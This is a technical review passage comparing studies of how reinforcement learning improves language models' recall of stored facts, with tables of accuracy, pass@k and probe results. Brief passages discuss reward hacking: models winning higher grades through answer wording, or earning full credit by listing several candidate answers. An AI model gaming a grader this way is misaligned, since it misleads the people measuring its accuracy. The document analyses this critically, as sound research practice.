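Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. They used 2,000 to 10,000 training questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), PopQA and SimpleQA. For every test question, they retrieved the most similar training questions and asked a larger model whether any concerned the same fact. This check removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

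Two questions count as the same fact only if they ask about the same relation for the same subject. In the researchers' example, "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" can stay in the test even if a training question asks who created Hermione Granger. A model could learn the author's name from the training question and use it to answer the test question, although such close pairs are probably too rare to explain large gains.

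Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated training facts from test facts more strictly. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur close together in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occur close together, and tested it on 208 questions whose subject and answer do so more than 100 times. The model had answered all of these questions wrongly in three runs. The two sets share no relations. The training questions ask for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the test questions ask mostly for composers, parents, capitals and birthplaces. Dolma only approximates Qwen3-8B's pretraining data, as the researchers acknowledge.

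Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using only TriviaQA. They then tested it on TriviaQA's test questions and four other datasets. Zhang and colleagues object that this design does not distinguish better access to facts from exposure to them.

### The gains

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the reference answer to its own most common wrong answer. In rejection fine-tuning, the model samples five answers to each question and trains on a correct one, repeating this for up to 15 rounds.

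| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.15% | 63.54% | 23.52% | 5.43% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.45% | 62.35% | 29.52% | 5.43% |
| Preference optimization | 30.48% | 64.40% | 24.49% | 5.11% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70% | 65.21% | 27.75% | 5.52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39% | 69.89% | 31.44% | 4.74% |

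The other two models followed the same pattern.

| Accuracy | OLMo: Natural Questions | OLMo: TriviaQA | OLMo: PopQA | Qwen: Natural Questions | Qwen: TriviaQA | Qwen: PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.79% | 54.86% | 21.07% | 21.42% | 49.39% | 16.96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.39% | 57.67% | 25.74% | 23.67% | 51.79% | 22.07% |
| Preference optimization | 23.06% | 55.62% | 21.28% | 22.94% | 52.43% | 17.82% |
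| Rejection fine-tuning | 25.33% | 59.63% | 25.93% | 27.03% | 53.65% | 21.16% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.91% | 65.85% | 27.48% | 34.12% | 59.94% | 22.27% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 10 points on average, excluding SimpleQA, and by 14 on Natural Questions. An older algorithm, PPO, did about as well as GRPO. Models trained on one dataset also improved on the others, except SimpleQA. Taking the starting model's most frequent answer out of 32 samples barely helped, because the correct answer was usually not the most frequent one.

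SimpleQA accuracy stayed between 3.6 and 5.5 per cent for every model and method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a model that is almost never right gets almost no rewards to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, hardly improved on SimpleQA either. Models of this size probably store few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the low scores are consistent with a knowledge ceiling.

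In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on rare facts raised accuracy on frequent ones from 0 to 10.1 per cent, or 21 of 208 questions. Supervised training on the same rare facts reached 0.96 per cent, or two questions. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers chose questions that the model had missed in three runs. A model that gets a question right one time in five will still miss it in all three runs about half the time, so some answers would have been right on a fourth attempt without any training. The supervised result suggests that there were few such answers, although supervised training on unknown facts can also damage recall, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

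Ma and Hewitt scored each answer in two ways. Exact match requires the reference wording. For the looser score, another model extracts the answer from the response, and the response counts as correct if the extracted answer contains a reference answer.

| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, before | 36.5% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Exact match, after | 63.6% | 18.2% | 17.0% | 3.3% |
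| Looser score, before | 60.1% | 30.7% | 25.5% | 3.5% |
| Looser score, after supervised training on its own correct reasoning | 63.8% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| Looser score, after reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 34.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% |

On the looser score, the model gained 9.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.2 on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.5 per cent.

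Better reasoning does not obviously explain these gains. Average reasoning length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement when they read the reasoning. Often the trained model reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the starting model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling at once. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico.

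### Why fresh answers matter

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with six training methods that differ in where the answers come from and how often the model writes new ones.

| Method | Answers used in training | Correct out of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference answers | 2 | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, once | The model's own correct answers, sampled once | 5 | 2.40% |
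| Offline GRPO | All of the model's own answers, sampled once | 7 | 3.37% |
| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | All of its own answers, resampled on each pass through the questions | 16 | 7.69% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, repeated | Its own correct answers, resampled for each batch | 20 | 9.62% |
| Online GRPO | All of its own answers, resampled before each update | 21 | 10.1% |

Frequent resampling accounts for most of the gain. Online GRPO beat offline GRPO by 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 11.1. It beat the version that resampled once per pass by 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 7.2, so the test is too small to show whether resampling before every update helps further. Ma and Hewitt found something similar on TriviaQA, where supervised training on correct reasoning sampled once gained 3.7 points, compared with 9.9 for reinforcement learning.

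The groups disagree on whether the model also needs to learn from its wrong answers. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, while rejection fine-tuning discards them. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods when both used fresh answers. Yang and colleagues found a large one for Llama on Natural Questions, where GRPO scored 46.39 per cent and rejection fine-tuning 36.70 per cent. They concluded that the contrast between right and wrong answers matters. However, their rejection fine-tuning resampled once per round, not for every batch, which may have lowered its score. The interval for the difference that Zhang's group measured runs from −3.9 to 4.8 points, so the group could have missed a modest benefit from wrong answers.

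Sampling fresh answers during training probably matters because the gains compound. If training makes a rare correct answer twice as likely, the next set of samples contains it twice as often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. A fixed set of answers contains only what the starting model produced.

### Which failed questions the training repaired

To find out where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled the starting model 128 times on each test question. They call the number of correct samples the fact's accessibility. They then took the questions that the starting model got wrong with greedy decoding and checked how many the trained model got right, also with greedy decoding. They call this the repair rate.

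| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Share of failed questions repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The more often the model produced a fact before training, the more likely that fact was to become its first choice afterwards. Facts with 9 to 16 correct samples had a probability of roughly 10 per cent before training, and about half of them became the model's first choice. The model had received no reward for these questions, so training must have changed something more general than its answers to individual questions.

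The top row of accessibility is odd because, if the correct answer appeared in more than half of the samples, the greedy answer should nearly always be correct too. The model may have spread the correct answer over several wordings, none of which began with the most probable token, or the judge may have rejected the wording of the greedy answer. In either case, the model already had the answers to the repaired questions in this row.

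Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. With one or two samples, the trained models did about as well as the starting models with 16 or 32. The gap between them narrowed as k rose and was much smaller at 256. If training improved access to stored facts, it should raise forced-answer accuracy and leave pass@k roughly unchanged at large k, which matches these results. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct answers that had low probability more likely and does not add new facts.

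### Which training questions helped most

The same group then divided the training questions by how often the model answered them correctly in 128 samples, and trained separate models on equal-sized subsets. Training only on questions with no correct samples recovered about 83 per cent of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70 per cent for questions with 3 to 64 correct samples and 31 per cent for those with 65 or more. Training on the first two groups together recovered all of the gain. This is surprising because one would expect the most useful questions to be those the model sometimes gets right, which give it both successes and failures to learn from.

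Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the never-sampled questions, about 18 per cent of the data, "drive" about 83 per cent of the gain. The subsets' shares of the gain add up to 184 per cent, so they can't be portions of one total. The model must have learned much of the same thing from different subsets, as it would if training taught a general way of answering and the particular facts mattered less.

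GRPO's formula partly explains why hard questions can be so useful. This version of GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 or 0, and m correct answers in a group of five, each correct answer has an advantage of √((5 − m)/m). A lone correct answer gets 2, while each correct answer in a group with four gets 0.5, so training reinforces the rare success four times as strongly.

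Rare successes occur. Training went through the questions eight times, with five rollouts per question each time, so the model attempted each question 40 times. A fact that never appears in 128 samples could still have a probability as high as 2.3 per cent of appearing in any one sample, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that probability, it would appear at least once in 40 attempts about 61 per cent of the time.

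*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes the same point about smaller samples. It tests recall with eight samples per question and warns that facts a model recalls with a probability below about 10 per cent often produce no correct sample. Whether such a fact gets zero hits or one is largely luck, so a "never sampled" fact has a low but unknown recall rate.

### How much of the gain is answer form

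A model can also score higher by putting an answer it already knew into a form the grader accepts. In Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA results, exact match rose by 27.1 points and a looser score by 9.9, so most of the rise in exact match came from wording. Their reward encouraged this because it was twice as large for an exact match as for a longer answer containing the reference.

Yang and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge answers by meaning in both training and testing. To check the judge, people graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected some that they accepted.

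| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 45 | 59 |
| People accepted | 56 | 64 |
| Correct answers the judge missed | 11 | 5 |

The judge's count of correct answers rose by 14 and the people's by 8. The researchers take the better agreement after training as evidence against reward hacking, and suggest that trained models give more definite answers that are easier to grade. If so, part of the measured gain comes from easier grading. The judge recognized 80 per cent of the correct answers before training and 92 per cent after. Applying these rates to Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions gives a rise from about 37.5 to 50.3 per cent, a gain of 13 points instead of the measured 16. The same correction would turn Llama's 6-point gain on TriviaQA into a 3-point loss, which is hard to believe. The judge probably missed fewer correct answers on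 TriviaQA than these rates imply and more on Natural Questions, so the true gain on Natural Questions would be smaller than 13 points. With only 100 answers at each stage, these corrections are imprecise.

Two other results count against answer form as the main explanation. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model thousands of answers in the expected form, yet it changed accuracy on Natural Questions by only −0.7 to 2.6 points. A reward for exactly matching the reference should also teach the expected form, but it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.7 points, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 for the judge's reward. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak result to sparse rewards, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Neither comparison is conclusive, because supervised training may have taught the right form while damaging recall, and an exact-match reward can teach form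 only on questions where the model already sometimes produces the reference wording. Most of the gain on Natural Questions probably comes from better recall, with a smaller part from form.

On PopQA, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning produced 73 to 96 per cent as much gain as reinforcement learning, depending on the model. PopQA's training and test questions follow the same few patterns, such as "What genre is Holiday?". A model can therefore score higher by learning what kind of answer each pattern calls for and which answers are common, without recalling anything better.

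The reward used by Zhang and colleagues has a related weakness. It gave full credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in a response of up to 10,000 tokens, so a model could earn full credit by naming several candidates. If their final test used the same check, online training could have taught the model to list more candidates, which supervised training on short answers would not do. Extracting a single answer before grading, as Ma and Hewitt did, would rule this out.

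The form of the answers could help explain why questions whose correct answer was never sampled were so useful. If the reference answer is a full date and the model always gives only the year, the judge might mark all 128 samples wrong, although the model knew the answer. Training on such questions would teach the model how much detail the judge requires, which would help on many other questions.

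### Lucky guesses and what pass@k can show

At large k, pass@k also counts lucky guesses. A model choosing at random among 100 plausible answers has a 92 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 256 samples, and a model choosing among 1,000 has a 23 per cent chance. The starting models' high pass@256 therefore includes both facts they store and facts they can guess, and two curves can meet at k = 256 for either reason. Training also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which would lower its pass@k at large k and narrow the gap further.

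In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model can be right about things it never read. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events after March 2025, too late to appear in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They dropped every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. On the remaining questions, the 7-billion-parameter model still chose the right option about a third of the time. Luck should matter less in the experiments by Yang's group, because open questions leave far more room for wrong guesses than multiple-choice ones, but its effect can't be zero.

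Guessing is a weaker explanation for the facts that never appeared in 128 samples. If a model guessed at random among 100 answers, the right one would be missing from all 128 samples only 28 per cent of the time, and training would not tend to make that answer the model's first choice. Something must have favoured the correct answers over all the others for the trained model to get 6 to 13 per cent of these questions right. A weak stored association would do this, as would a hint in the question, such as a surname that suggests a nationality, or a change in wording that satisfied the judge.

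Researchers could separate these possibilities by looking up the subject and answer of each repaired and unrepaired question in the pretraining text, a check that Yang and colleagues did not run. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the same model that Ye and colleagues checked against its training corpus. If nearly all the repaired facts occur in that corpus and the unrepaired ones often don't, the training improved access to things the model had read. If the training repaired facts missing from the corpus just as often, the model was guessing better. A fact's presence in the corpus would be an imperfect sign that the model knew it, because a model can read a fact without storing it.

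Pass@k can also rise at large k without any new knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset tested, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned version of SimpleQA, it nearly doubled pass@k. The parameters are the same in both conditions, so reasoning only helped the model reach facts it already stored or could work out. If a model has learned to reason differently, as GPT-OSS-20B may have, a higher pass@256 would therefore not prove that it had learned facts. The models in the experiments by Yang's group did not reason, so their pass@k results are easier to interpret.

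### The facts in the training questions

Yang and colleagues measured pass@k on questions kept out of training, and a fact learned during training shows up only in questions about that fact. Their result supports the view that training unlocked test facts the model already knew, but it doesn't show whether the model also learned some of the facts in its training questions.

The closest evidence is the reward on training questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples, which started near zero and rose steadily in all three models. The researchers interpret this as suppressed knowledge coming to the surface, but the reward could rise in the same way if the models guessed right answers by chance and training reinforced them. For a question with 1,000 equally plausible answers, the right one would be missing from 128 samples 88 per cent of the time and would appear at least once in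 40 attempts about 4 per cent of the time. For 100 plausible answers, the figures are 28 and 33 per cent. The models could therefore have learned some of these answers from the reward, although the gains on held-out questions show that training also had a more general effect.

The rare facts that Zhang and colleagues used raise the same issue. If Qwen3-8B had never encountered them, every correct answer it gave in training was a guess. That is plausible for the 161 questions about genres, which have a few common answers, but much less plausible for the 180 about film directors. The gain on other facts could have come from rewarding a few hundred correct answers, whether the model remembered or guessed them.

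In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model retains the facts it trains on, but their training method supplies the answers. Their benchmark, BLANK, contains 776 documents about things that Qwen3-4B could not answer questions on or that appeared after its training ended. They report that ordinary GRPO often fails on such facts because every rollout scores zero and the model learns nothing. They therefore train the model with supervised learning first, then with a version of GRPO that adds the correct answer to each group as an extra rollout.

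Suppose a group contains four wrong rollouts and the supplied answer. The average reward is 0.2, so the supplied answer has an advantage of 0.8 and training pushes strongly towards it. Its advantage falls to 0.2 once three of the four rollouts are right, and to zero when all are right. The supplied answer therefore has the most effect while the model does not know the fact. Hou and colleagues apply an ordinary supervised update to it, scaled by this advantage. The usual correction for answers that the model did not write would shrink the update almost to nothing when the model gives the answer a very low probability. That would leave only the penalties on wrong answers, which make the model forget without teaching it anything.

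The full method did about as well as supervised training at recalling single facts, and better on questions that combine several facts or need an inference. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model use new facts once it has received them from something other than a verdict.

Plain GRPO on the same documents, with verdicts as the only feedback, would directly test learning from rewards. Researchers would quiz the trained model on its own training questions, reworded so it could not rely on their original phrasing, and sort the results by how many plausible answers each question has. If the guess-and-confirm argument is right, the model would learn some nationalities and professions, which have few common answers, and almost no dates or personal names.

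## Facts that models store but do not state

The more facts a model stores but seldom produces, the more verifier training could gain from better recall. Several groups have estimated how many such facts models store without doing factuality training, some by comparing released models and others by testing a single model in different ways.

### Released models on short questions

Besides their training experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested eight pairs of publicly released models. Each pair has an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning model writes out its thoughts before answering. In one test, MedConceptsQA, the models choose which of four descriptions fits a medical code. For example, code 57.95 stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter. In another test, PopQA, the models answer questions with no options to choose from.

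The researchers used three prompts. The first asked for only the answer, and the second asked for an answer with an explanation. The third, a structured prompt, told the model to recall a code's chapter and category before choosing an answer. On PopQA, it told the model to recall related facts first. The table shows accuracy by majority vote over three runs.

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation | Structured prompt |
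|---|---|---|---|
| Medical codes: DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 54.1% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Medical codes: DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 77.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Medical codes: Kimi-K2.5, instruction-tuned | 69.9% | 73.4% | 87.5% |
| Medical codes: Kimi-K2.5, reasoning | 90.5% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| PopQA: DeepSeek-V3 | 43.0% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| PopQA: DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| PopQA: Kimi-K2.5, instruction-tuned | 50.7% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
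| PopQA: Kimi-K2.5, reasoning | 59.7% | 70.0% | 68.2% |

On medical codes, the structured prompt cut the gap between the DeepSeek models from 23.7 points to 7.5, and the gap between the Kimi models from 20.6 to 3.6. On PopQA, it eliminated the DeepSeek gap of 8.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the Kimi gap on PopQA fell from 12.7 points to 3.3, but the 12.7 was measured with the prompt that asked for an explanation. With the answer-only prompt, the gap was 9.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned models already store most of the missing facts but lack a way of retrieving them.

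The prompts complicate this comparison. Reasoning models still reason internally when told to give only the answer, so the first column compares a model that writes before answering with one that can't. The second prompt asks for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't help the model reach it. Only the structured prompt lets an instruction-tuned model reason in writing before it answers, and some of the benefit may come from the writing rather than from stepping through the hierarchy.

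A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the exact fact. In the catheter example, the wrong options concern the eye, the joints and the heart, so a model can pick the right description for 57.95 if it knows only that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder. Zhang and colleagues also built a test of 94 patent codes whose wrong options are close neighbours of the right one. There, the structured prompt raised DeepSeek-V3 from 39 correct answers to 52 but lowered R1, the reasoning model, from 60 to 54, so the gap between the two models narrowed partly because R1 got worse. PopQA provides the best evidence of stored facts, because the model has to produce the name itself. DeepSeek-V3 gained 13.9 points there from a prompt that contained no facts.

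Reasoning doesn't always help with hierarchies. When asked to find the nearest common ancestor of two patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 recalled short paths better than the reasoning model R1, scoring 0.865 against 0.725 when the two paths had two steps in total. R1 did better from four steps upwards and led by 0.107 at six. The exact length at which R1 overtakes V3 is uncertain because there were only 20 questions at each length, but the pattern suggests that reasoning helps most when a model must recall several linked facts.

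None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the developers of public models combine several stages of training and don't fully disclose them, so a reasoning model may differ from its partner in its data as well as its algorithm. DeepSeek-V3.1 avoids this problem because it runs with reasoning on or off using the same parameters. The gap between its two modes on medical codes was 26.8 points with the answer-only prompt, and the structured prompt closed it completely. On PopQA, the two modes scored the same. Since both modes store the same facts, the gap on medical codes must come from how the model uses them. But a comparison within one model can't show what training contributed.

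### Why writing first helps

*Thinking to Recall* tests whether the content of a model's reasoning matters. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be switched off, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named subjects. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain depended on the amount of filler and not just on being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, up to about 2,000 tokens of filler helped, and more than that hurt accuracy.

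Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. The filler contains no facts, so any fact it helps the model produce was either already stored or guessed more accurately from stored information. The structured prompt may have helped DeepSeek-V3 partly by giving it this extra computation.

Filler never produced the full benefit of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* also tests whether the content of the reasoning helps. Another model listed the facts mentioned in the reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off, Gemini answered better when the prompt contained this list than when it contained filler of similar length. For example, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with no list, but the right one after seeing its own list of the first nine. The paper calls this factual priming.

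The benefit was no larger for questions labelled as complex than for simple ones, though there were few complex questions and the estimates were imprecise. This result fits better with improved recall than with step-by-step deduction. Ma and Hewitt found that models trained to reason recalled facts better when instructed to think step by step, so by default these models leave some stored facts unused.

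### Lower precision in long answers

The result is very different for long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts on the six benchmarks from their training experiment.

| Average over six benchmarks | Precision | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
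| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

The reasoning models were less precise on every benchmark. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had beaten V3 on PopQA with the answer-only prompt, and so had the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B, presumably QwQ, which scored 38.6 per cent against 25.2. (Another table in the same paper gives the instruction-tuned Qwen 30.2 per cent, which would make the gap smaller.)

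The results are compatible because a wrong guess on a short question scores no worse than a refusal, whereas precision in a long answer also depends on how many doubtful facts the model includes. Suppose two models could state the same 60 details about a person. The first model's best guess is right for 24 of them, and it states the 30 it is most confident about, and 18 of those are right. The second model's best guess is right for 30, and it states all 60. The second model recalls more and makes more correct claims, but its precision is 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

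QwQ fits this pattern, with roughly 71 claims per answer compared with 43 for Qwen2.5-32B (estimated by dividing correct claims by precision). GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred QwQ's answers 68 per cent of the time, so the extra claims didn't make them seem worse. R1 doesn't fit, because it stated fewer correct claims than V3 and more false ones. Whatever helps R1 recall single facts didn't carry over to long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models mainly on mathematics and code, where nothing in the reward checks facts about the world.

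Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 samples of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

Hard questions could produce both false reasoning and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question. They plotted accuracy after false reasoning against accuracy after correct reasoning, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. Slopes below 1 suggest that false facts lower accuracy even when the question is the same. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, however, because some questions had as few as ten samples of one kind of reasoning, and random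 error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect.

If false facts in the reasoning harm the answer, long answers should suffer more, because planning them involves more facts. If each fact is right 95 per cent of the time, reasoning with five facts has a 77 per cent chance of containing no errors, compared with 13 per cent for 40 facts. The model may also reason about only a few of the claims it states.

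Keeping only the samples whose reasoning contained correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. The researchers suggest rewarding correct facts in the reasoning during training. Ren and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, but it did little to reduce wrong answers, so the gain from selecting samples may be hard to reproduce through training.

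### Looking inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the difference between retrieving and storing facts in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They wrote each of 100 medical codes as a question ("What is the description of...") and as a statement that included the right description. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, to compare Qwen2.5-32B's last-token activations before and after further training.

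| Average similarity to the pretrained model | Questions | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled (trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers) | 0.808 | 0.892 |

In every version, further training changed the activations for questions more than those for statements. Zhang and colleagues infer that training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact.

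The evidence that models store facts they do not state is weak. The difference between questions and statements doesn't track recall. It is about 0.01 in both the instruction-tuned and the reasoning model, although the reasoning model recalls much more, and it is largest in the distilled model, which did slightly worse than the instruction-tuned one on medical codes. The statements also contain the right description, so their activations may reflect the words the model has just read, whether or not it stored the fact. Repeating the test with false descriptions would show whether the similarity depends on stored facts.

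A more direct test is whether right answers can be told from wrong ones using the model's activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, based on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

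For example, researchers asked Google's Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called B58. Two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones give eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether each answer was true put it higher in five. A probe, a simple classifier that the researchers had trained on the model's activations, ranked all eight pairs correctly.

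The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat the best external score for all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was true already worked well.

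The researchers also measured how often each way of choosing an answer gave the right one.

| Accuracy | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Probe chooses among 1,000 samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe chooses, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| At least one sample is right | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

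The right answer appeared among the samples for 44.3 per cent of questions, about twice the greedy accuracy. But the probe selected it in only about half of those cases, which suggests that some of them were lucky guesses. In about 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. If the probe is reliable, even pass@k at very large k misses some stored facts.

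### Could the probe supply the knowledge?

A probe learns from labelled answers, so it might pick up facts or patterns that the model doesn't use. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the probe linear and removed test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that a person in one set didn't appear as a spouse in the other. They ranked answers to the same question, whereas earlier studies often classified separate statements as true or false, which a model might do by detecting its own uncertainty without knowing the right answer. Orgad and colleagues had already used a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers, an early sign that activations contain usable information about correctness.

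These precautions don't rule out every shortcut. The probe's correct examples were greedy answers that exactly matched the reference wording, while its incorrect examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more likely. The probe could learn from this to score clean, conventional names higher. That would raise the score of a reference answer added by the researchers, since it is the one candidate the model didn't write.

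In the accuracy table, the probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points when it chose only among the model's own answers, and by 10.8 points when the reference answer was added. The extra 8.3 points could come from knowledge that the model never states, or partly from the probe favouring well-formed names. Adding a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type, such as the name of another person's spouse, would separate the two. If the probe often ranked that answer first too, the 9 per cent figure would be too high.

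The external scores were also at a disadvantage because the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions but didn't train the model to judge its own answers. The 40 per cent gap is relative to the three external scores they tried, and a better way of asking the model might reduce it. The knowledge would still be real, but some of it would be easier to reach than the word "hidden" suggests.

### Missing facts and unrecalled facts

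*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google study, tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It uses only what the models write, not probes, so it can include closed models. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can usually complete the original passage, cut off just before the fact, or answer a question placed after that passage. It counts as knowing the fact if it usually answers four questions about it correctly without the passage. Two ask for the fact in the order of the original text and two in reverse. For example, one asks where Oasis played their first gig, and another asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

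GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Recall was the main problem for less popular subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least-read fifth and 84.6 per cent from the most-read fifth.

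Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four. If it passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, it would encode 99 per cent of facts and know 66 per cent, even though the tests were equally difficult. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is smaller. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the text, and 74 per cent when they reversed it. So for ordinary questions, the share of encoded facts it can't recall is closer to a sixth than a third.

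The passage could also make facts easier to guess. It is typically about 100 words long, and a model might infer the next name from the surrounding details without having stored the fact. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts and turned reasoning off for this test to limit inference. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, so the passages don't make most answers obvious. But larger models are better at guessing from context, so GPT-5 could still have guessed some of them.

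The effect of reasoning gives some support to the passage test. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts the model had encoded but not recalled, and only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts it hadn't encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if the test measured only guessing, although facts that are easy to infer from a passage may also be easier to work out by reasoning. Running the test on pages about events after a model's training ended would show how often the passage alone is enough to pass.

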